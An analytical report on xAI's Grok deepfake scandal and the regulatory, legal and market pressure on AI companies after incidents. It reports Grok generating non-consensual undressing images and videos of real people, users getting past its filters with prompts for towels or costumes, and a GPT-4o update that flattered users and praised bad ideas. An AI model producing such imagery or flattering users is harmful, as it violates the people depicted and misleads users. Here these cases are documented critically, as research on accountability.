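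A more innocent explanation is that xAI dealt with public posts first because they did the most damage. Its lawyers later told Offlimits, the Dutch charity that took the company to court, that strict safeguards had applied worldwide, on the website as well as X, since at least 20 January. That is hard to reconcile with what the Times found two days later. The Amsterdam judge also pointed out that the lawyers had not listed the phone app.

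Apple found X acceptable before the Grok app, which matches the order of improvement in the measurements. Apple probably deserves credit for at least some of the later work on the app, since it rejected one version, named a penalty and then approved a better one. Its influence over the earlier changes on X is uncertain without the dates of its demands. Comparing Grok on iPhones and Android phones in January would have been a good test, because Google is not known to have demanded anything, but nobody seems to have done this.

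The threats also differed in how soon they could take effect. Ofcom could impose an enormous fine or ask a court to block X, but neither was going to happen in January. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explains that the regulator can start the court process for a block only while a breach is continuing, and that the process does not allow "particularly speedy action" (Griffiths, 2026). A company can therefore avoid a block by improving its product before Ofcom gets to court. Indonesia and Malaysia, by contrast, had already blocked Grok, and Musk knew from Brazil's ban on X in 2024 that a government could keep a block in place.

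The evidence suggests that pressure from governments led to the limits that varied by country, and that pressure from Apple led to at least some of the changes to the app. Any of the pressures that had begun by 14 January, including criticism, could have been enough to produce the general limit on X. Criticism alone is the least convincing explanation, since Musk had spent the first days of the scandal joining in.

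### Whether the limits held

Testers found gaps almost immediately. On 16 January The Guardian reported that it had turned photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the result on X without any sign of moderation. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors in the output of Grok's image generator, and reported them to the French authorities. Conger and colleagues noticed that Grok's account on X now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

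On 6 March, lawyers for xAI and X wrote to Offlimits that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people. Three days later, in the best-documented test, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man, and Grok produced a video of him undressing without checking whether he had consented. The lawyers reasonably asked for the account details, exact prompts and dates so that their clients could investigate and close any gap, and Offlimits sent examples two days later.

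NBC News found that by April the volume of such images was well below January's level, but it had documented dozens of cases over the previous month in which Grok sexualised people without their consent. According to 9to5Mac, users got around the filters by asking for towels, sports bras and skintight superhero costumes. X replied that it strictly prohibits using its tools to undress real people, and listed safeguards including prompt filters, continuous monitoring and real-time analysis of attempts to evade them.

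In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform. This suggests that xAI was not removing what the tool had already made. It is weaker evidence about the filters than the tests in March and April, because old pictures on a server don't show that the tool will make new ones.

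So the January concession only partly worked. Grok has not gone back to posting sexualised images by the million, but people who tried could still get them months after the company had said that its safeguards were in place everywhere. These tests do not show how often that happened, because journalists and campaigners look for failures. A few dozen examples are compatible with a filter that stops nearly every attempt or one that stops only half.

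### The Dutch order and its price

Jahangir (2026) explains in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* that Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. It sent a letter demanding changes on 4 February, filed its case on 19 February and obtained a binding order on 26 March, seven weeks after the letter. By then, Ofcom had been investigating for ten weeks, and it had still made no provisional finding in October.

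The judge could rule against the companies without finding that Grok's safeguards usually failed, because Offlimits's video had raised reasonable doubt about the safeguards and the companies had not shown that they worked. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) describes the order. Grok may not generate images that wholly or partly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and it may not produce child sexual abuse material there. X may not offer Grok while it can still do either. The companies must also tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied. The judge rejected the argument that users alone are to blame, reasoning that the companies have to prevent unlawful results even though other people write the prompts.

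Offlimits (2026) argues that the order is effectively worldwide, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives, and so the only sure way to protect Dutch residents is to stop undressing anyone. This is the winning side's interpretation, and the company could try to comply with a narrower fix. NBC's April findings overlap with the first weeks of the ban, but they would show a breach only if the people pictured lived in the Netherlands.

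A company that disobeys the Dutch court's order must pay €100,000 a day. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) puts the ceiling at €10 million for each of the three companies in the case, which they would reach after 100 days. The combined maximum of €30 million was about $35 million at the exchange rate on the day of the ruling. SpaceX had acquired xAI the month before, and its AI business brings in that much revenue in about ten hours at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX has also disclosed a litigation reserve of $530 million. The reserve covers more than Grok, so it doesn't show how much SpaceX expects this scandal to cost, but it does show that the company plans for legal bills many times the Dutch penalty.

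An owner who weighed only the money might therefore decide to pay, but the order matters more for what it could lead to. A second judge, in the Netherlands or elsewhere, can cite the first ruling and set a higher penalty. A company that defies a court also gives regulators and app stores a better reason to act. On the day of the ruling, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on services that undress people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026).

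### Where the cases stand in December 2026

Ofcom's investigation was still open at its last update, on 14 October. The regulator had narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content and had not issued the provisional notice that must come before any penalty. It promised another update before the end of the year.

The inquiry has produced one definite change, though not to Grok. Ofcom found that in some circumstances accounts that had not proved their age could see pornography on X. It told the company, which changed the system immediately, and Ofcom then dropped that part of the case without ruling on whether X had broken the law. The cause of the change is unusually clear because the regulator described a specific fault in private and the company fixed it. X also benefited, because it now faces a smaller investigation.

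The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms. It had already fined X €120 million under the same law over other matters. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. When it announced the case, it said the risks "appear to have materialised". More than ten months later, it has not reached a decision. Vergnolle calls the case a critical test of the law, because few kinds of content are as clearly illegal as sexual images of children, and a regulator that cannot enforce the rules here will struggle to enforce them on disinformation or addictive design. Meanwhile, the US government is pressing European regulators to enforce the law less.

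The progress of the French and Irish authorities is less clear. French prosecutors are looking into both the images and Musk's part in the scandal. Ireland's data protection regulator is handling a case because X's European company is based in Dublin.

The British Labour MP Jess Asato, one of the people whose image users sexualised, asked the High Court in July to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such an order would go further than the January restrictions, which xAI adopted voluntarily and can loosen at any time.

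In the United States, xAI is both defending itself and attacking. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes a proposed California class action alleging that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abusive images and then trains it further on them. No court has ruled on those claims.

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August, forbids companies to let users turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original didn't show. Penalties run up to $500,000. xAI sued three days before the law took effect. A federal judge refused in September to block it, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reported, but on 2 October an appeals court suspended enforcement while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI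 Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Minnesota's lawmakers had passed the bill almost unanimously, so xAI had little hope of getting it repealed.

The newest rule is in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which since 2 December has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general-purpose tools such as Grok as well as apps built to make such material. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that companies may not put a system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against this material. That requirement fits the Grok case, where the dispute is over how well the filters work, though the meaning of "adequate" could be argued over at length.

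The fines are much larger than the Dutch ones. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), they can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Seven per cent of SpaceX's AI revenue for the third quarter would be about $530 million, and the whole company's annual turnover is several times that quarter's AI revenue. Musk has to take a threat of that size seriously even if he thinks a fine is unlikely. If the full fine were $2 billion, a 2% chance of it would be an expected loss of $40 million, which is more than the Dutch order could cost him.

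The EU's ban is far from fully enforced. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban began. Officials are also pressing the companies that distribute such tools. Wyden, Markey and Luján wrote to tech companies again in November, this time about nudification apps in general and the advertisements for them. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that, on the day the ban took effect, the Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain what they are doing to keep these apps from spreading on their platforms.

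## How often AI incidents are followed by change, and whether it lasts

xAI made its first changes to Grok within about two weeks of the scandal, and a Dutch court later ordered it to go further. Most AI incidents lead to less than that. Volunteers and researchers maintain public databases of such incidents, and several recent studies have used them to count what happened next.

### What usually follows an incident

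In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a database that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. Only some of the incidents involve frontier AI companies; others involve organisations such as airlines and police forces. The researchers read 200 incidents closely to draw up a list of ten types of response. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to identify which of these had occurred in each of the 1,060 incidents, based on its summary and linked articles.

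| Response | Share of incidents | Who did it most often |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by whoever was responsible | 51% | Companies |
| Investigation | 34% | Regulators |
| Lawsuit | 17% | Users who were harmed |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 11% | Companies |
| Fine, ban, prosecution or dismissal | 11% | Regulators |
| Change to the system's design | 11% | Companies |
| Public outcry | 9% | The general public |
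| Change to a law or an internal policy | 7% | Governments and regulators |
| Compensation | 6% | Companies |
| Withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% | Companies |

Only 15% of incidents led to a remedy (punishment or compensation), and 28% led to a reform (a removal, redesign, withdrawal or new rule). Companies were more than four times as likely to make a statement as to redesign the system.

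These categories are broad. A regulator's fine counts as a remedy even if the victims get nothing and the product stays the same. Deleting one harmful video counts as reform, and so does a new law that the company opposed. The 28% therefore overstates how often companies changed the way they work. The total also depends heavily on the definition used. In an earlier pass by hand, the researchers included investigations with real consequences and judged that 671 incidents, or 63%, had led to something beyond words.

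The language model also made mistakes. On 200 incidents, 20 for each response, its answers matched the researchers' 87% of the time overall, 85% for withdrawals and 80% for compensation. Errors of that size matter most for rare events. If the model missed a withdrawal in one in twenty of the incidents where it reported none, the true rate would be about 9%, not 4%.

Press reports are also incomplete. Journalists cover the start of a scandal more thoroughly than its aftermath, and companies may fix faults without telling anyone. Apple's demands to xAI, for example, stayed secret for about three months. Unreported fixes make change look rarer than it is. Unreported incidents probably have the opposite effect, because companies would have felt little pressure to act on them.

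These figures also don't show what causes companies to change. Serious incidents tend to attract lawsuits and give engineers good reason to redesign a system, so lawsuits and redesigns would often occur together even if lawsuits never influenced companies. To test whether lawsuits lead to redesigns, researchers would need similar incidents that nobody sued over, and the dates of each step. A table like this one would record the outcry, investigations, lawsuits and design change in the Grok scandal, but not which of the pressures led to the change.

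The study includes little on whether changes last. Xiao and colleagues point out that companies do not have to explain a withdrawal or stick to it, and that similar features sometimes return in modified form.

### What companies tell investors afterwards

A company's later statements to investors can also show whether an incident changed anything. Companies that sell shares to the US public must describe their important risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings the companies involved made before and after them, using 24 types of risk.

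For half of the incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. In 5% of cases, the company began to mention the risk only afterwards. In 1%, it rewrote a warning to refer to the incident.

Companies were much more likely to warn about harms that could cost them money. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This fits the simple model of a company that weighs little besides losses, because the public can rarely sue over disinformation. But the researchers could see only the filings, not the costs, so some companies may have faced a serious loss and not disclosed it.

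Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies did not mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies began to mention many kinds of risk at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests they were reacting more to the general attention to AI than to their own failures.

Allmendinger and colleagues also describe companies that changed a product. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after an accident. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure. Their sample leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which they link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. SpaceX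 and Anthropic now file with the SEC as public companies, so a later study could include them.

### Six ways to resist a demand

Counting outcomes reveals little about how organisations avoid change. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, followed 43 disputes in which somebody made a specific demand of a specific organisation. They picked well-documented cases that differed from one another, so the proportions in their sample are not base rates. They found six kinds of response:

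- Denying responsibility. Air Canada claimed that the chatbot that had misled a customer was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions".
- Denying the harm or playing it down. Cruise at first left out key details when it told California regulators about the accident, in which its car had dragged a pedestrian.
- Restricting who can complain, and where. When people in Arkansas sued over an algorithm that had cut their home care, the state argued that they had to exhaust its own appeals process first.
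- Justifying the algorithm. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called the system that assigned school-exam grades in 2020 "robust" before his government dropped it.
- Keeping information secret. Idaho said that the formula it used to set care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was a trade secret.
- Conceding a little, or late. Amazon appealed against a French fine for its monitoring of warehouse staff and carried on with the practice in the meantime.

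xAI used at least three of these over Grok. It blamed users, its lawyers denied that the tool permitted the images, and its first limit on adult images left the tool available to anyone who paid. Such responses can help a company even when they eventually fail, because the people making the complaint have to spend time and money disproving them.

### Why some disputes end quickly and others stall

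Pi and colleagues identify five factors that influence the outcome:

1. How tangible the harm is, and how easily outsiders can trace it to someone's decision.
2. Whether the challengers form a visible coalition.
3. What the organisation would lose by complying, and whether it has a workable alternative.
4. Whether anyone has the power and jurisdiction to enforce a decision.
5. How the challengers frame the problem, for instance as one person's bad luck or as part of a pattern.

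In the earlier model, a workable alternative means a company loses less by conceding, and enforcement makes penalties both more likely and larger. A coalition mostly adds to disapproval.

In four disputes, the organisation abandoned the system within the year the dispute began. Stanford University dropped an algorithm that had reserved only seven of its first 5,000 Covid vaccine doses for junior doctors. The British government gave up its exam-grading system, a US eating-disorder charity shut down a chatbot that gave harmful advice, and the South Korean company Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Lee-Luda. In each case the harm had already happened, people could see whose decision had caused it, and the organisation had an alternative that was easy to adopt. The British government, for example, could use teachers' assessments instead.

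Other campaigns stalled despite plenty of support. Opponents of face recognition in São Paulo's metro have been fighting it for more than four years. Protests by Google employees helped end Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, but did not stop Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that bars Google from withdrawing its services. A widely publicised open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems had no real effect. Pi and colleagues say these campaigns stalled because the harm was mostly still in the future and the demands threatened something the organisation badly wanted to keep.

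The study's own data suggest that future harm is less of an obstacle than this implies. In 2019 campaigners persuaded San Francisco to ban city agencies from using face recognition, largely to prevent abuses that had not yet occurred. They could win because the city's legislators had the power to bind its agencies, and the legislators voted for the ban by eight to one. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a data centre within a year. A quick end does not always mean success, though, since three of the 13 disputes that the study lists as starting and finishing in the same year produced only a symbolic result.

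The most important finding for an owner who ignores criticism is that a strong coalition cannot make up for a lack of enforcement. Pi and colleagues compare the authors who won a settlement from Anthropic over pirated books with the campaigners who obtained European fines against Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. Both groups had good evidence and organised support, but only the authors had a court that could make the company pay. Clearview has largely avoided its fines. The cases also differ in the law involved and how much each company had to lose, so the comparison supports the claim but does not prove it.

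Even a favourable ruling may not be enough to secure change. After Idaho cut people's budgets and refused to reveal its formula, they argued that they'd had no fair chance to challenge the decision. They won on that argument, and in 2017 the state had to agree to replace the system. It had still not finished in 2026, about 14 years after the dispute began.

Coalitions can matter a great deal when they create new enforcement. For example, survivors of deepfake abuse and their allies campaigned for the Take It Down Act, a US federal law against sharing intimate images without consent. Companies may also act before they are forced to, as Character.AI did when it restricted minors' chats while lawsuits against it were still under way. A credible threat of enforcement may have been enough in that case, although media scrutiny had also grown.

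Apparent victories also call for caution because abandoned systems can "reincarnate" elsewhere. Pi and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues' *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) for this warning, and for the idea that publicity and reputational damage can give an organisation more reason to act. The paper examined 40 cases in which organisations gave up an algorithm after a backlash. Because it covers only abandoned algorithms, it can help explain why organisations gave them up, but it cannot show how many similar campaigns failed.

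### Promises to the White House

Companies often respond to public concern by promising to behave well. In 2023, 15 companies agreed to eight White House commitments on AI, including testing their models for dangers and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if the documents showed that it had done what the question asked about. Two researchers scored every answer independently, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

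The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Eleven scored nothing for protecting model weights, the files a thief would have to obtain to copy a trained model. Early signatories scored higher than later ones, but this does not show that signing changed their behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' practices may already have suited the commitments.

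### Safety grades, and xAI's missed deadline

A more recent scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers a wider range of conduct. It grades nine companies on 37 measures, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, collects public evidence and sends each company a survey. Seven outside experts then assign grades. The July 2026 edition used evidence up to 3 June.

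| Company | White House commitments kept, on published evidence | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Google | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

xAI had received a D in the previous edition. The new one added a measure of how companies handle major safety incidents, and its evidence covered the months of the Grok scandal, which may account for part of the fall.

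xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it made a similar promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies that signed there agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set limits on severe risks, and the companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. xAI published only a draft in time for Paris. The draft applied to future models, and in it xAI promised a revised version within three months. xAI published that version in August 2025, more than three months late.

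The content also fell short. The Future of Life Institute credits xAI with publishing a fuller framework since then, but found no procedure connecting a breach of its limits to a decision about releasing the model. This makes the limits "effectively non-binding", although the purpose of the Seoul promise was to commit companies to such limits.

xAI's competitors have also gone back on promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels, and some now make a pause depend on what their rivals do. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that does not, and nobody fines it for changing its mind. Over the same period, companies published longer and more detailed safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. The timing suggests that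 the law was better than voluntary promises at getting companies to write things down, though the reviewers still found many of the frameworks weak.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Both scorecards rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so companies control their own scores, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret scores zero for security, although there are good reasons to keep some methods secret. Meta received a point for protecting children because it partnered with a child-safety charity, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Companies that don't generate images or audio got full marks for labelling them.

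A high score is therefore better evidence of openness than of safety. A company could raise its score considerably by writing better documents, without changing any product. Openness still has some value, because outsiders can more easily hold a company to a rule it has published.

The AI Safety Index depends less on paperwork, because it also considers benchmark tests, which put the same questions to different models, and companies' records of actual incidents. But the experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each measure, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. xAI and three other companies did not answer the survey, so the experts had less information about them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts are prominent critics of the industry. It also quotes Mistral, the French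 company that received the lowest score, objecting that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

The difference between a C+ and a C probably means very little. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is harder to dismiss, because journalists, campaigners and a court found serious faults in xAI's safeguards by other means. The similar rankings in the two scorecards are weaker evidence than they seem, since both scorecards drew on many of the same kinds of documents.

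The institute wants its grades to put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them had taken part, though there was hardly any interest at the start. But answering a survey does not mean a company has changed its products, and participation has not risen recently. Five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition, according to *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), and five of nine answered for the July 2026 edition.

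## Public criticism and departing customers

A poor safety grade, an angry article or a campaign to delete an app can cost a company money in several ways:

- Customers cancel, or new ones choose a rival. This is a bigger danger where switching is easy, as it is between chatbots that do much the same things for similar prices.
- Investors sell, and the share price falls. OpenAI has no public share price yet, but investors can still offer it less in its next fundraising round.
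- Skilled researchers turn down jobs, or want more money to take them.
- Politicians see that a company is unpopular and decide that there are votes in regulating it.

### What boycotts and protests achieve

Boycotts succeed fairly often, but seldom by reducing sales. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied why some companies concede to boycotts, using a sample of large US companies that newspapers had reported as boycott targets between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies in the sample, 53 (37%) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media coverage, and coverage mattered more if the company's reputation had recently declined. Whether its sales had been falling made no significant difference.

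Boycotts probably succeed less often than a sample drawn from national newspapers suggests, because the sample leaves out boycotts that no journalist noticed. Other counts are also lower. The Kellogg School of Management reports that about 25% of 133 boycotts won a concession, and Kellogg Insight reports 22% of 210 in a later study.

King explains in *Do Boycotts Work?*, from the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, that sales hold up during a boycott partly because shopping is a habit, so people who denounce a company may keep buying from it. Other critics were never customers, which is why animal rights activists can't take much business away from KFC. *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*, from the University of Iowa, describes newer research by Danye Wang, who tracked shop visits and card spending at more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020.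 Wang found that consumer campaigns rarely succeeded, and suggested that shareholders, suppliers and regulators may have much more power.

Chatbot users can switch more easily than most shoppers, since a rival's app takes a minute to install and is often free to try. Businesses that have built software around one company's model have more work to do before they can leave.

Investors react to protests, but only slightly. King and the sociologist Sarah Soule studied 342 protests against US companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. From 20 trading days before a protest to five days after it, the target's shares did about 1% worse on average than the market's movements would predict. When King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other important company news, the shortfall was 0.4%. Most of the period measured came before the protest, so some of the shortfall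 may reflect whatever the protesters were angry about.

Share prices fell more after protests about workers or consumers, and after protests that got longer newspaper reports. The number of protesters made no significant difference. Share prices fell less at companies that had already been in the news often, perhaps because investors learned little from the protests. If that explanation is right, a protest against Musk should have little effect on SpaceX's shares, because investors have been reading about his controversies for years.

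King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, found that continuing coverage of a boycott further lowered the target's share price, and that a fall in the share price slightly increased later coverage. A campaign that stays in the news can therefore do more damage than its first few days suggest. But King has said that companies might do better to wait, because so many boycotts now compete for attention that the public soon moves on.

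### Answering with good publicity

A boycotted company can try to repair its image without meeting the boycotters' demand. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes it considered indecent, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring support for "traditional American values on television", as King recounts.

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, found that companies commonly respond to boycotts by publicising good deeds, such as charitable gifts and environmental programmes. Across 221 boycotted companies, the average number of press releases about such deeds rose from 2.42 in the six months before a boycott to 3.37 in the six months after. Similar companies that were not boycotted showed no such rise, which makes it more likely that the boycotts caused the increase. None of the releases mentioned the boycott.

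The companies did more to publicise their good deeds than to increase them. Their press releases after a boycott were no more likely to announce a donation, and the donations they did announce were no larger. Companies also issued more of these releases when the boycott got more coverage, so the attention that makes a concession more likely also leads companies to do more public relations.

For an indifferent owner, a press release is an especially cheap way to reduce the chance that customers or regulators will act. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company with the voice-cloning tool, gives $1 million to a charity for fraud victims. If the gift makes the app store even slightly less likely to remove Larkspur's app, it may be worth more to the company than it costs, even though fraudsters can keep using the tool.

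### When the victims are not the customers

How much a scandal costs a company depends on whom it has harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) measured this in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, using an unusual feature of British financial regulation. Until about 2011, regulators normally made a case public only after they had finished it and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same time, so the researchers could subtract the fine from the fall in the company's value and treat the rest as damage to its reputation.

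In 40 cases from 2001 to 2011, nothing seemed to have leaked before the announcement and no other news interfered with the measurement. Shares in these cases fell over the three days around the announcement by an average of 1.68% more than the market's movements would predict. The loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fines and compensation.

The average change in share price differed sharply depending on whom the company had harmed. In the 26 cases where it had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling people unsuitable financial products, its shares fell by an average of 2.62%. In the other 14, where it had harmed third parties, for instance through weak checks on money laundering, its shares rose by an average of 0.24%, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

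This makes sense if customers mainly want to know how a company will treat them. Savers who learn that their bank has cheated other savers may worry about being next, but they have much less reason to leave if the bank failed to stop a criminal from laundering money.

Many of the people whom AI products harm are not customers of the company responsible, so they cannot cancel in protest, as Larkspur's subscribers could if it overcharged them. When fraudsters deceive parents with a cloned voice, the customers are the fraudsters, and they are satisfied with the product. The women whom Grok undressed in images in early 2026 also had no subscription to cancel. On this evidence, a company may lose more business over a chatbot that gives its users bad advice than over one that helps them hurt somebody else.

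The comparison with AI is limited because fourteen cases are too few to rule out a small loss, and most of those breaches were technical matters that few people outside finance would have noticed. Sexual images of children cause much more public anger than late reports of share transactions. Business customers may also leave to protect their own reputations, since a retailer whose website uses a notorious chatbot may have to explain that choice.

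In a VoxEU column, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties than for harm to customers, because the market already punishes companies for harming customers.

### A test of naming companies

The closest thing to a controlled test of public criticism in AI involves early face-analysis systems, which are much simpler than today's frontier models. In 2018, the Gender Shades audit tested how well commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The audit named the companies and published their error rates.

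In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months of it.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
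| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon's error rate in August was close to IBM's and Megvii's rates before anyone named them. This suggests that being named made a difference, and that the whole industry had not improved at the same pace.

The comparison is weaker because the first audit did not test Amazon and Kairos, whose systems might have been improving from an even worse start. The auditors also did not choose the companies they named at random. Those companies knew exactly which test they had failed, so they could have worked specifically on that test.

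Even so, the result is an exception to the pattern in Armour and colleagues' study. The people these systems misclassified were mostly not the customers, which were businesses. But a system that misreads faces is also a worse product for its buyers, and the companies could fix it without giving up revenue. Critics who wanted companies to stop selling face analysis to the police were asking for a much more expensive change.

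### Reversals within days

Frontier AI companies have several times backed down soon after users or critics complained. In each of the following cases, the company could do so without giving up much.

In February 2024 people noticed that Gemini, Google's chatbot, was drawing German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google had tried to make its pictures of people more diverse and had failed to allow for requests where this made no sense. On 22 February, about three weeks after introducing the feature, it stopped Gemini from drawing people, and it began to restore the ability only in late August. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% on the Monday after the pause, reducing the company's market value by roughly $90 billion, though no one can say how much of the fall was due to Gemini. The pause itself cost Google little because the feature was new and brought in hardly any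 money.

OpenAI backed down even faster in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and praise plainly bad ideas. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. Some of its testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had gone ahead because users in trials seemed to like the new version. Withdrawing it may therefore have reduced use of ChatGPT. But the previous version was ready to restore, so OpenAI had almost nothing to build.

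In August that year, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which upset customers who had grown attached to the old model's warmth. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring it back for paying subscribers. Restoring the model used computing power, but it also gave the protesters a reason to pay. About six months later, in February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

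Critics objected to flattery in April, but in August customers demanded the return of a model that many people considered too eager to please. Customers have influence because they pay, and what they want is sometimes worse for them or for others.

OpenAI changed the rules about likenesses in Sora, its video app, within weeks of launching it on 30 September 2025. Living people were supposed to give permission before anyone could put them in a video. The rule did not cover historical figures, and users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused such videos, and OpenAI said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it not to use their likenesses. Four days later, after the actor Bryan Cranston found that Sora could imitate him without his permission, OpenAI promised stronger safeguards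 in a joint statement with him, the actors' union and talent agencies.

With these changes, OpenAI gave up some videos that users enjoyed making. But it also wanted to do business with Hollywood, and estates and actors can sue, so it is hard to attribute the changes to public disapproval alone.

Anthropic's reversal in October 2026 concerned a law it wanted Congress to pass. Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the state-law provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Anthropic gave up little by promising this, since no product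 or revenue depended on the wording. It could also keep the limits on the government's power to block a model.

When reversing a decision costs little, companies may do it this quickly because they agree with the criticism, or because even mild embarrassment outweighs the expense. These cases provide little evidence of how companies respond when a change would threaten a large part of their income.

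### The Pentagon dispute

A dispute in early 2026 put much more money at stake. Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and its model Claude was already in use on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

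Anthropic did not give way by the government's deadline of Friday 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. The designation put far more of Anthropic's business at risk than the contract alone, because companies that work for the Pentagon might also have to stop using Claude in that work.

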